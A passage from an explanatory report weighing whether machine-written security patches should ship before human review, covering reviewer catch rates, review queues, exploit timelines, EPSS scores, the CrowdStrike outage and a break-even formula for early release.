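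A small sample gives only a rough estimate of a check's catch rate, r. If a check catches 23 of 33 wrong patches, the 95% interval for r runs from 53% to 83%. With q = 0.67 and a = 0.9, the share of passing patches that are correct could be anywhere from 80% to 91%. It is often simpler to run all the checks on the labelled sample, count how many of the patches that pass every check are correct, and calculate the Wilson interval for that share.

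## What human code review adds

Some wrong patches pass every automatic check because catching them requires knowing what the program should do. A maintainer may know, for instance, whether callers of `store` can handle truncated data. The protection review gives depends on the share of wrong patches that reviewers catch, and patches are delayed while they wait for review. People also write wrong fixes, so it is fair to judge machine-written patches against human ones.

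### How often human fixes are wrong

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for bugs that had reached users of Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were wrong and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at once, the share was 39%. The people who wrote and reviewed the wrong fixes usually didn't know the code well enough, and developers who had never changed those files before wrote 27% of the wrong fixes.

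Security fixes can also fail, and Woo et al. (2025) warn that developers may think software is safe when a patch has only partly closed a vulnerability. They cite Li and Paxson (2017), who collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects, then searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or the first fix. For 440 vulnerabilities, the changes were more than a day apart. Li and Paxson read the changes for 50 of these and found that 26 had an incomplete first fix and 17 had a fix that introduced a new error. Four had both problems.

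Scaled up, that means about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and 5% were harmful, with roughly 11% having at least one of the two problems. The true share is probably higher, because the search found a follow-up only if its author had mentioned the vulnerability or the earlier fix. Incomplete fixes typically stayed incomplete for six months.

Developers write incomplete fixes for reasons similar to those behind wrong machine-written patches. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) lists three: the developer was misled by the surface symptoms of the crash, overlooked similar modules, or made a mistake in the logic. The first leads to patches that fix only the symptom, and the second is the mistake the agents made when they overlooked mongoose's duplicate code.

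On these figures, about one in nine human security fixes is wrong, compared with about one in three plausible machine-written patches for compact flaws. The real gap is probably smaller, because human errors were counted only if somebody later noticed them, while researchers searched for errors in the machine-written patches with the official fix available.

The human rates are also little help in estimating what share of wrong fixes reviewers catch, because they describe fixes that had already been through whatever review the project had. Reviewers could have stopped most of the wrong fixes or hardly any, and either would be consistent with 11% being wrong afterwards.

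### What people do with a wrong patch

An experiment can directly measure what human review adds by giving people patches known to be wrong. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, had 40 computer science students repair real bugs in Java projects. The students had a median of six years' programming experience, and each had about 30 minutes for each of four bugs.

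For each bug, a student received no suggestion, the developer's fix, a correct machine-written patch or a wrong one. All the suggestions passed the project's tests. The students didn't know which kind they had, but the researchers had told them that passing the tests does not prove a bug is fixed. They submitted these patches:

| Suggestion | Correct | Passed the tests but wrong | Failed the tests | No patch |
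|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong machine-written patch | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct patch, by a machine or the developer | 83 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last row counts nine sessions twice, because for one bug the machine-written patch was identical to the developer's.

Of 40 students given a wrong patch, 27 submitted a wrong patch that passed the tests. Even if the other 13 all recognised the problem, the catch rate would be only 33% (95% interval 20% to 48%). More experienced programmers did no better. The students did rate the wrong suggestions lower than the correct ones, so they had some sense of the difference.

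People also write overfitted patches on their own. When the students had no suggestion from a machine, 6 of the 21 patches that passed the tests were wrong (29%).

If two thirds of an agent's plausible patches are correct and developers treat them as these students did, about 73% of the patches that developers submit and that pass the tests would be correct, up from about 67%. Maintainers who know the code should do better than students who are new to it, but they may have less time. The students spent over 23 minutes on average on each bug with a wrong suggestion, which a busy maintainer may not be able to do.

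*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (Tao, Kim and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 95 graduate students, software engineers and online workers tried to fix five real bugs. For each bug, they received either the name of the faulty method or one of two patches from the repair tools of the time. Both patches passed the tests, but developers and students in an earlier survey had found one of them more acceptable. Participants' submissions were correct 48% of the time with only the method's name, 71% with the higher-rated patch and 33% with the lower-rated one, so the lower-rated patch was less helpful than no patch. The survey ratings reflected both correctness and readability, so these figures don't show how often people catch wrong patches.

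Picking the correct patch from several that pass the tests isn't easy either. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) showed two groups of developers the faulty line in C programs and gave one group five patches that passed the tests, one of them correct. The group with the patches produced no more correct fixes than the group without them and was no faster.

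### A first test with security patches and a language model

These experiments used ordinary bugs, and their tools dated from before language models wrote whole patches or from the early days of machine learning in repair. In June 2026, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues published *Helpful or Harmful?*, which describes a planned experiment on vulnerabilities and gives the results of a pilot. They expect people helped by a language model to work faster but produce more "fake fixes", patches that pass the visible functional tests but leave the vulnerability open.

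Eight PhD students took part in the pilot. Each repaired four vulnerable Python programs, two by hand and two with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. They could search the web in both conditions and had 20 minutes per program. The task description explained what the program should do but not where the flaw was. The students could run the visible tests as often as they liked. After they submitted a patch, hidden tests ran other attacks on the same flaw.

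| | By hand | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 16 | 16 |
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Passed the functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Passed the security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |

The result for fake fixes goes against what the researchers expected, but two fake fixes are far too few to count as evidence. Even if the model made no difference, both would be among the manual submissions about one time in four.

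The pilot also can't show whether wrong suggestions led people astray, because the researchers didn't plant any wrong answers. They offered everyone the same prompt, which the students could change or replace. Participants who knew little about the databases involved said they relied on the assistant and checked its output very little, which shows how people could be misled. Biolo and colleagues plan to run the main experiment with 60 freelance developers.

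In an earlier experiment that they summarise, 76 participants used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had altered to recommend MD5, an insecure method of scrambling passwords. Warnings did not stop the participants from relying on it.

### Reviewers who aren't looking for security flaws

Reviewers' findings depend heavily on their instructions. In *Less is More* (2022), around 150 developers reviewed code that contained two planted vulnerabilities. Of those given no security instructions, 3% found the first vulnerability and 21% found the second. Among those told to pay attention to security, about 46% and 62% did. The uninstructed group had only about 33 people, so 3% is one person, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

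*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes an experiment in which developers first reviewed code with an input validation flaw as they normally would. The researchers then told those who missed it that the code contained a vulnerability and asked them to look again. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), which summarises this line of research, reports that developers often missed a well-known, easily detected flaw, but that many found it after the warning.

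A reviewer of a security patch already knows that the old code was vulnerable, so the figures for the instructed group are probably the better guide. But knowing about the old flaw can also mislead the reviewer, because a patch that visibly deals with the reported attack looks finished. It is as easy to ask the reviewer to find another way to reach the flaw as to ask whether the patch looks right, and the first request resembles the warning that helped in these experiments.

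### AI reviewers beside people

Sashiko is the Linux Foundation's AI system for reviewing proposed changes to the Linux kernel. It covers every patch sent to the kernel's mailing lists, and Google pays for its computing. The foundation's *About Sashiko* reports a test on the latest 1,000 changes that developers had marked as fixing an earlier one. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs that those changes had repaired, all of which human reviewers had missed.

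Sashiko's README concludes that the system is in some sense already better than people. The test can't show that, because it contains only bugs that people missed. A test containing only bugs that Sashiko missed would favor human reviewers in the same way.

However, this is the right kind of sample for a project that wants to use an AI reviewer alongside people, because it shows what the AI finds after human review. If human reviewers stop a third of wrong patches and the AI finds 53.6% of the rest, together they find 69%. That holds only if someone acts on the AI's reports and the model hadn't learned about the bugs from their published fixes.

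The figure also leaves out false alarms, which kernel developers disagree about. According to *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Andrew Morton wants to make Sashiko's reviews mandatory for changes to the kernel's memory management, citing a hit rate of about 60% on real bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes and others object that Sashiko is noisy and adds work for maintainers who are already overloaded. Stoakes points out that the 60% is a share of reviews, and one review can contain several comments, so the share of comments that are wrong is higher than the figure suggests. The article's author suspects that some of the annoyance comes from reports about bugs the recipient did not create.

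Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 patches for the web framework Django, all of which had passed the original tests. At its high effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches and 2 of the 35 correct ones. At those rates, if 67% of patches were correct before review, about 81% of the patches it accepted would be correct. A review cost about 12 cents and typically took less than a minute.

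At low effort, Opus caught 18 of the 55. In some of these reviews it gave a verdict without reasoning first, and it approved the patch every time. None of 20 repeated reviews at high effort changed the verdict, so running the same reviewer again doesn't provide a second opinion.

The true catch rate may be higher than 30 in 55. For 32 of the wrong patches, the bug report may not require the behaviour the patch got wrong, so it may have been reasonable to accept some of them. Overly strict tests cause the same problem in benchmark scores.

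Here are the measured catch rates side by side:

| Reviewer | Problem to find | Caught | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers without security instructions | two planted vulnerabilities | 3% and 21% | not measured |
| Developers told to look for security problems | the same two | about 46% and 62% | not measured |
| Students given a wrong patch | an incomplete or mistaken fix | at most 33% | not comparable |
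| Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort | a wrong patch that passed the tests | 55% | 6% |
| Sashiko | kernel bugs that human reviewers had missed | 54% | not reported |

The rows differ in too many ways to rank people against machines. They also leave out the reviewer who matters most here, a maintainer checking a plausible security patch in a project they know well. There seems to be no good measurement of how often such maintainers catch wrong patches.

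AI and human reviewers probably also misjudge some of the same patches. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge*, 14 of a language model's 22 wrong verdicts were on patches that the human raters had at first disagreed about. The wrong patches that AI and human reviewers catch therefore probably overlap, as they do with similar automatic checks.

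### When patches arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose a team can review ten patches a week but receives twelve. The backlog grows by two every week, so after ten weeks, twenty patches are in the queue and a new one has to wait two weeks for review.

Waits grow long even before a team falls behind. In the simplest queueing model, patches arrive at random, some take longer to review than others, and the team takes them in order. The average time from submission to verdict, in weeks, is then

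1 / (patches reviewed per week − patches arriving per week)

with the first number being what the team could review if it were never idle. With five arrivals a week, a patch takes 1.4 days on average. With nine it takes a week, and with nine and a half it takes two. An agent that raises the number of patches from five to nine a week therefore makes each wait five times as long, though the team still keeps up. For a security patch, all of this is exposure time.

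Reviewing security patches first shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for everything else. This works as long as security patches are a small share of the total, which may no longer be true once agents write most of them.

Code review is under pressure in some projects. Shen and colleagues cite a developer who used an agent to submit as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years without one. They also cite telemetry from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per pull request rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

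Other teams have responded by reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined over 2,000 public code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. Over the period, the share of pull requests formally reviewed by a second person fell, and people left fewer comments per thousand changed lines. Review declined for both AI-assisted and other pull requests. AI-assisted ones received less review than the others, but this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submits.

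*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub collection got no review. Other AI agents did most of the reviews that took place, and people often took part by steering the agent instead of assessing the code themselves. A patch may therefore be marked "reviewed" even though no person assessed it.

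It is less clear that thinner review has let more bugs through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change than in the week after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they were mainly busier. The analysis could not determine whether a fix concerned the same code as the earlier change, so it is weak evidence either way.

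*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced later bugs back to the changes that caused them. Merged pull requests from agents contained such changes less often than human ones at every stage of a project, though the difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter of the project's life. Agents may get easier tasks, and the sample excludes pull requests that reviewers rejected. These results are not specific to security patches, whose remaining flaws can stay hidden until an attacker looks for them.

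### Whether an overloaded review is still worth having

People who consider review indispensable argue that only a person can judge what the software is meant to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a small experiment with five short functions at a time, offers some support for this. Claude found every textbook mistake, such as a loop that stops one step too early. When a bug broke a business rule that the code didn't state, AI reviewers found it between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the function and the model. Wrong patches that break normal behaviour often involve unstated rules of this kind.

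The argument for human review is strongest when the reviewer knows the unstated rule. The people who reviewed the wrong fixes studied by Yin and colleagues may often not have known it. A team can also write such a rule down once and give it to an AI reviewer or turn it into a test, which would leave less for people to catch.

The opposing view is that a review by an overloaded team mostly adds delay. If 33 of 100 plausible patches are wrong, reviewers who catch a third of the wrong ones stop 11 and let 22 through, while the 67 correct patches wait in the same queue. Reviewers who catch 80% let only about 7 through, with the same delay. The delay is easier to defend at 80% than at one third, where sending every patch to a tired reviewer may well protect users less than sending a few difficult ones to somebody with time to read them.

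The studies so far don't settle which description fits a given project, but the project could test this by mixing plausible patches known to be wrong, taken from the measurement on past vulnerabilities, with correct ones in its ordinary review queue. Someone outside the review team would add the patches, keep a list of the wrong ones and make sure that none of those reached users. The project would record each verdict, the reason for it, the time spent reading and the time spent waiting, with separate results for patches that leave the flaw open and patches that break something else. A rejection for poor style shouldn't count as a catch, because the reviewer would probably have approved the same mistake in tidier code.

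The test should run during both busy and quiet periods, since the dispute is about what happens under a heavy workload. Giving an AI report to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers would also show whether it helps them or only gives them more to read.

Thirty wrong patches are enough for a rough estimate of reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers stop 10 of them, the 95% interval runs from 19% to 51%, and if they stop 20, it runs from 49% to 81%.

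## The cost of waiting and the cost of a bad patch

While a patch waits for review, attackers may exploit the vulnerability it would fix. The risk of waiting depends on how likely they are to do so during the wait, and for most vulnerabilities the chance is small. A wrong patch also causes harm, some of which stays hidden for months.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

The usual measure is time to exploit, the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack that uses the flaw. It is negative if the attack came first. A flaw that attackers use before a patch exists is a zero-day, and one that they first use afterwards is an n-day. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, has calculated the mean for flaws going back to 2018:

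| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The security company Duo reported the first three values, Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* the fourth, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* the last two. *LLMs and the kernel security process*, a 2026 slide deck by Kroah-Hartman, a member of the Linux kernel's security team, gives 63 days for 2018, 32 for 2020, 5 for 2024 and −7 for 2026. These are Mandiant's values, but the 5 days belong to 2023 and the −7 to 2025.

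In Mandiant's own summary, *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) concludes from the mean of −7 days that exploitation routinely begins before a patch is out. That may well be true, but a mean can't show it. If attackers first exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean is −7 days even though nine of the ten flaws were patched before they were exploited. In 2023, by contrast, the mean was still positive even though attackers had exploited 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's sample (70%) before a patch existed.

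Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so a growing number of zero-days does not explain the fall since 2023 either. The means are also based on rough dates. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on the 2023 figures, notes that the date of the first attack is often missing, or known only to the month or quarter.

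Most importantly, the sample contains only flaws that attackers used, so a mean of −7 days doesn't imply that a newly reported flaw is probably already under attack. The mean does imply that attacks on some flaws are well under way when the patch is ready, and every day of review prolongs those attacks.

A patch is still useful after attackers have started exploiting a flaw, because more attackers usually follow. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server as a zero-day in 2025, and that three more exploited it after Microsoft had released patches.

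### What CISA's list adds

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, an order to federal agencies that a newer one has since replaced, states that attackers had used fewer than 4% of the vulnerabilities known since 2019. Of the vulnerabilities attackers did use, 42% were used on the day of disclosure, 50% within 2 days and 75% within 28 days.

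These percentages give a rough estimate of the risk of a week's delay. Suppose attackers will use 40 of 1,000 newly published flaws. Two days after publication they are already using 20, and over the next 26 days they start using another 10, which is fewer than 3 a week. For a flaw that has been public for two days, most of the risk in waiting another week therefore comes from attacks that have already begun, perhaps unnoticed. If there is good evidence that nobody is attacking yet, a few days' review adds little risk for a typical flaw.

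More recent figures mostly measure the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on a list. They disagree by a factor of 16:

| Source | Flaws covered | Median time to listing |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 (2026) | CISA's list, 2025 | 5 days (8.5 in 2024) |
| Barracuda's *The KEV gap* (2026) | CISA's list, published since 2022 | 9 days |
| Aviatrix | CISA's list, 2023 to 2026 | 15 to 44 days, depending on the year |
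| Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* | VulnCheck's list, first half of 2026 | 80 days (120 in 2025) |

All four sources are security companies, and much of their disagreement comes from which flaws they count. A sample of recent flaws leaves out the slow cases, because a flaw published last year can't have taken three years to reach the list. Attackers also return to old flaws, which raise the median in any sample that includes them. VulnCheck's list is broader than CISA's and contains many flaws in WordPress plugins. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy servers, and CISA had listed only 12 of them.

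A listing date is also later than the first attack, often by an unknown amount. The share of flaws that attackers use on or before the day of publication is more useful than these medians for estimating the harm from a delay. Garrity puts that share at 23.4% of the 495 flaws VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, down from 28.9% in 2025.

### Exploits built from patches

A published patch shows which lines were wrong, and an attacker can use them to work out an attack. This used to take skilled people days. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Himanshu Anand, a Cloudflare security analyst with more than ten years' experience, did it in half an hour with a language model's help, starting from security patches for the web framework React. Although this is one person's account of one case, it suggests that it is unwise to count on a week without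 attacks after a patch is released.

Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready has become harder too. When Anand reported a fault that let customers of an online shop pay nothing, he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Reports were arriving about every four days, and anyone who meant to exploit the fault would not have reported it. In another case, a researcher had agreed with Linux distributions to keep a kernel flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. Other people had found the same class of flaw and published it within hours. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

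So far, these cases haven't shown up as a general surge in early attacks. According to Garrity, about 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. Rapid7, however, counted 146 newly published severe flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. But Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes a zero-day exploit held by an attacker, the first that the company believes was developed with AI.

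Attackers can face other obstacles even when an exploit is available. Help Net Security, citing Mandiant's analysis, reports that 72% of the flaws published in 2023 for which somebody had released a PoC or exploit had no known attacks. Attackers quickly used an authentication flaw in a WordPress payment plugin because the attack was simple and they could automate it. A memory flaw in Fortinet's firewall software got immediate publicity and public exploits, but attackers took much longer to use it because they had to get past several layers of protection. If language models make the difficult kind of exploit easy to develop, attackers will use more flaws as quickly as they used the one in the plugin, and past data will understate the risk of delaying a patch.

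### Turning a prediction score into a daily risk

According to VulnCheck (2026), attackers used barely 1% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025. This average is of little use for judging a single flaw, because the risk varies so much between flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published vulnerability a score from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that somebody will observe an attack using it in the next 30 days. A statistical model recalculates the scores daily from information such as the product, the type of flaw and whether exploit code is public.

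If the risk is the same every day, a score s corresponds to a daily chance of

1 − (1 − s)^(1/30)

| EPSS score | Chance per day | Chance during a 7-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 24.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.35% | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.034% | 0.23% |
| 0.001 | 0.0033% | 0.023% |

Waiting a week with the first flaw is about a thousand times as risky as waiting with the last. The average cost of waiting is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. For example, if 1,000 companies run the software, an attack would reach 5% of them, and each break-in costs $20,000, the total damage would be $1 million. A week's wait would then cost $245,000 on average at a score of 0.7 and about $230 at 0.001. Companies that never install the patch should be left out of the 1,000, because an earlier release doesn't help them.

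If an attack is already under way, its probability is 1, and the remaining unknown is how many companies the attackers reach per day. If they reach five a day, each day of review costs $100,000.

Attackers sometimes exploit flaws with low scores. According to GCVE, a vulnerability database, 227 of the 3,135 flaws that various lists record as exploited have a current score below 0.01. The scores aren't necessarily wrong. If 100,000 flaws each have a 0.2% chance of being exploited in a month, attackers will exploit about 200 of them. Some of the 227 may also have had higher scores when attackers were exploiting them.

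EPSS covers only published vulnerabilities, which limits its use in release decisions because an unreleased patch often concerns a flaw that isn't public. A project can instead use the scores of its own similar past flaws. It can also ask the four questions that CISA's June 2026 order sets for federal agencies: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, whether the attack lets them take control, and whether anybody is already doing it. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix the flaw if all four answers are yes. When CISA announced the order, it warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attack.

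### Four ways a bad patch does harm

According to Kroah-Hartman's slides, the best models are wrong about a quarter of the time, which is close to the more optimistic estimates of the error rate among patches that pass their tests. The harm from bad patches depends on both the error rate and the damage each error does, which varies with how the error appears and how soon.

| Harm | When people notice | What to count |
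|---|---|---|
| Outage | within minutes or hours | machines affected, hours down, work to restore them |
| Lost function | when somebody needs it | users affected, wrong results produced in the meantime |
| New hole | when a researcher or an attacker finds it | the same risk as any unknown flaw, for everyone who installed the patch |
| False assurance | when somebody retests, or after a break-in | the added exposure of users who think they are safe |

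An outage is the easiest of these to notice but can still be the most expensive. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks, which runs deep inside Windows. The update was a file of new detection rules that customers' machines installed automatically. It wasn't a patch for a vulnerability, and AI did not write it. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

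CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many machines were crashing every time they started, so they couldn't download the fix, and people had to repair them by hand. The damage from a bad update therefore depends on how many machines install it before anyone notices the problem, and on whether those machines can still download a fix.

The cause was a gap in the tests much like the one that let the n = 100 patch through. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the new type of rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. In testing and in the first rules that customers received, the 21st field was a wildcard that matched anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. One rule in the July file checked that field, which made Falcon read past the end of its list of values.

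Few patches can do damage on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage. A fix for an image library reaches users over days or weeks, as distributions and other projects pick it up, and a crash in one program rarely stops the whole machine from starting. CrowdStrike is the right comparison for software that updates itself everywhere at once and runs with high privileges. For most other software, an outage lasts roughly as long as it takes to go back to the previous version, which an operator can measure in a rehearsal.

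Lost functionality usually does less harm per hour than an outage but lasts longer. The defensive patch to PHP's `range()` would stop some pages with an error, which users would soon report. A patch like the one to `finish`, which leaves records out of a total, gives no error, so somebody may later have to correct months of accounts. Silent mistakes are therefore worth estimating separately from visible ones.

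New security holes seem to be the rarest of the four, judging by 1Password's experiment, in which under 5% of patches added one. The harm from such a hole can be estimated as that of an unpublished flaw in every copy of the patched version. It grows with the time until someone finds the hole, and there is no report or proof of concept to prompt anyone to look.

### When an incomplete patch is worse than none

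The harm from false assurance is harder to measure because it comes from precautions that people stop taking. Before the patch, a careful administrator might switch off the vulnerable feature, restrict it to trusted networks or watch the logs for attacks. After installing it, the administrator has good reason to stop. The project also closes the report, so nobody is working on a better fix. In Li and Paxson's sample of human-written security fixes, incomplete ones typically stayed incomplete for six months.

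Patch Day Alert (2026), a small security blog, describes a SonicWall firmware update for a firewall vulnerability that closed the faulty path in the code but did not rewrite the stored configuration setting that the attack uses. The flaw remained on an older generation of devices. An administrator who checked only the version number would have concluded that such a device was safe.

Publication makes this worse, because the patch shows attackers where the vulnerable code is. They can study what it blocks and look for a route it misses, as TrendAI's researchers did with LiteLLM. Suppose a flaw is secret, and the chance that an attacker finds and uses it is 0.1% a day. Waiting a week for a reviewer then carries a risk of 0.7%. If the project instead releases an incomplete patch that raises the daily chance to 1%, and nobody notices the gap for 30 days, the risk is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. These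 rates are invented, but the incomplete patch does more harm than the wait over a wide range of values, because it increases both the daily risk and how long the project is exposed.

A correct patch also reveals where the flaw is, but it protects everyone who installs it, so the disclosure harms only those who install it late or not at all.

If attackers are already using the flaw, a patch doesn't reveal its location to them, and blocking their current method at least forces them to find another. Even a patch that fixes only the symptom may then be better than nothing for some days, provided the maintainers say it is a stopgap and keep the report open. A patch also reveals much less when the code runs only on the owner's servers, because outsiders can't compare the versions.

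### A timing model from 2002

System administrators faced a version of this choice long before language models wrote patches. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, asked how long to wait before installing a patch that the vendor has already released. In their model, waiting reduces one risk and increases another. Other people install the patch first and discover whether it is faulty, while attackers learn about the flaw and acquire tools to exploit it. The administrator should install the patch at the earliest time t when

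p_fail(t) · e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t) · e_breach

The left side is the cost of installing. It consists of the probability that the patch is faulty, times the expense of recovering from a faulty patch, plus the expense of applying it. On the right are the probability and the expense of a break-in. If applying a patch costs almost nothing and recovering from a break-in costs C times as much as recovering from a bad patch, the rule becomes

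p_fail(t) ≤ C · p_breach(t)

To estimate p_fail, the researchers examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Of these, 24 had no patch. The other 112 had patches, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of them (18%). Adam Shostack, one of the researchers, put the rate at about one in six on a mailing list, and noted that most replacements came within about 30 days. Three of the 19 replacement patches were also faulty. Half of the 20 original faults were found within 17.5 days, but the slowest took 500 days.

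With C = 10, an administrator should install a new patch immediately if the chance of a break-in is above 1.8%. After 18 days, about 10 of the 20 bad patches are known, so 10 of the 102 that still look good are bad. The chance that a patch is bad has then fallen to 9.8%, which lowers the threshold to about 1%.

Beattie and colleagues could not measure p_breach, which varies from site to site, so they based their practical advice on the other half of the model, the risk of a faulty patch. The curve of discovered faults flattened at about 10 days and again at about 30, so they recommended installing patches at one of those two points. They also warned that they had studied few patches, so the bends in the curve might be accidental.

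The inequality is still sound, but the advice to wait 10 or 30 days is out of date. It relied on the risk of attack starting low and rising, which made sense when exploitation peaked long after the update. If a quarter or more of exploited flaws are attacked on or before the day they are published, p_breach is already high for those flaws when the waiting period begins. The advice also depends on other people installing the patch first. Beattie and colleagues joked in a footnote that it would become much less effective if everyone followed it. With automatic updates, millions of machines can install a patch within the same hour, which leaves no early users to learn from unless the vendor starts with a few.

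The model's assumption that a patch becomes more trustworthy the longer people use it without complaint fits machine-written patches particularly badly. It works for patches that cause crashes or break features many people need, but hardly works for a patch that leaves a security hole open, because that patch runs normally until somebody attacks it. The paper lists patches that fail to fix the problem among the risks, but counts only the administrator's wasted time as harm.

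Nobody is using an unreleased patch, so p_fail stays where the automatic checks left it until someone reads the code. It then drops by an amount that depends on the reviewer's catch rate. A ten-minute review after two weeks in a queue provides no more evidence than the same review on the first day.

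## The correctness rate at which releasing without review pays

For a patch that has passed every automatic check, a project can release it today or release it after a review. The inequality from Beattie and colleagues compares the risk of a faulty patch with the risk of a break-in, but it has no reviewer in it. Adding one gives a rule with five quantities:

- q is the correctness rate, the share of such patches that are correct.
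- V is the expected loss for each day the flaw stays open.
- T is the number of days the review takes, including the time in the queue.
- H is the further harm a wrong patch does, on top of the exposure during those T days.
- c is the reviewers' catch rate.

### Deriving the rule

If the project releases today and the patch is correct, there is no further loss. If the patch is wrong, the flaw stays open for the T days that a review would have taken, and the further harm follows. The average cost of releasing is therefore

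(1 − q)(VT + H)

If the project waits, the flaw stays open for T days whether the patch is right or wrong. The reviewer then stops a share c of the wrong patches, and the others go out and do their harm. The average cost of waiting is

VT + (1 − c)(1 − q)H

Releasing is cheaper when the first expression is smaller than the second. Cancelling what they have in common leaves

qVT > (1 − q)cH

The left side is the exposure that correct patches prevent by going out early. The right side is the harm that the reviewer would have prevented. Solving for q gives the break-even rate:

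q* = cH / (cH + VT)

The break-even rate falls when the flaw is more dangerous or the wait is longer, and it rises when the reviewer is better. It is 50% only if VT equals cH.

### Four cases

The amounts below are invented. In all four cases, the review takes two days and catches 80% of wrong patches. The last column shows what early release would gain or lose on average if 67% of patches are correct, the earlier estimate for compact security fixes.

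| Case | V per day | H | Break-even rate | Early release at q = 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk | $10,000 | $100,000 | 80% | loses $13,000 |
| Under attack | $200,000 | $100,000 | 17% | gains $242,000 |
| Rarely attacked flaw | $500 | $100,000 | 98.8% | loses $26,000 |
| A wrong patch is very costly | $10,000 | $10 million | 99.75% | loses $2.6 million |

The 95% interval around the 67% (58% to 76%) lies entirely on one side of the break-even rate in every row, so measuring the agent more precisely would not change any of these four decisions. Being wrong about V by a factor of ten could. In the last case, a project would need about 1,200 patches without a mistake to show that its agent is good enough, so in practice it has to wait.

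The break-even rate also depends on the review delay and the share of wrong patches that reviewers catch. If the moderate-risk patch would spend two weeks in the queue instead of two days, its break-even rate drops from 80% to 36%. If the wait stays at two days but reviewers catch only a third of wrong patches, the most that the students given wrong patches caught, the rate drops from 80% to 62.5%.

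Someone who knows the correctness rate but not the costs can turn the rule round. Releasing pays when

VT / (cH) > (1 − q) / q

| Correctness rate | VT / (cH) must exceed | V must exceed, if H = $100,000, T = 2 and c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.85 | $114,000 a day |
| 55% | 0.82 | $33,000 a day |
| 67% | 0.49 | $20,000 a day |
| 80% | 0.25 | $10,000 a day |

The 26% is 1Password's rate for six hard flaws, and the 80% comes from the best agents on the AI Cyber Challenge flaws. The 55% is a rough figure from *PatchBench*, where 83.1% of patches stopped the PoC crash but only 45.3% of tasks were solved, averaged over all agents.

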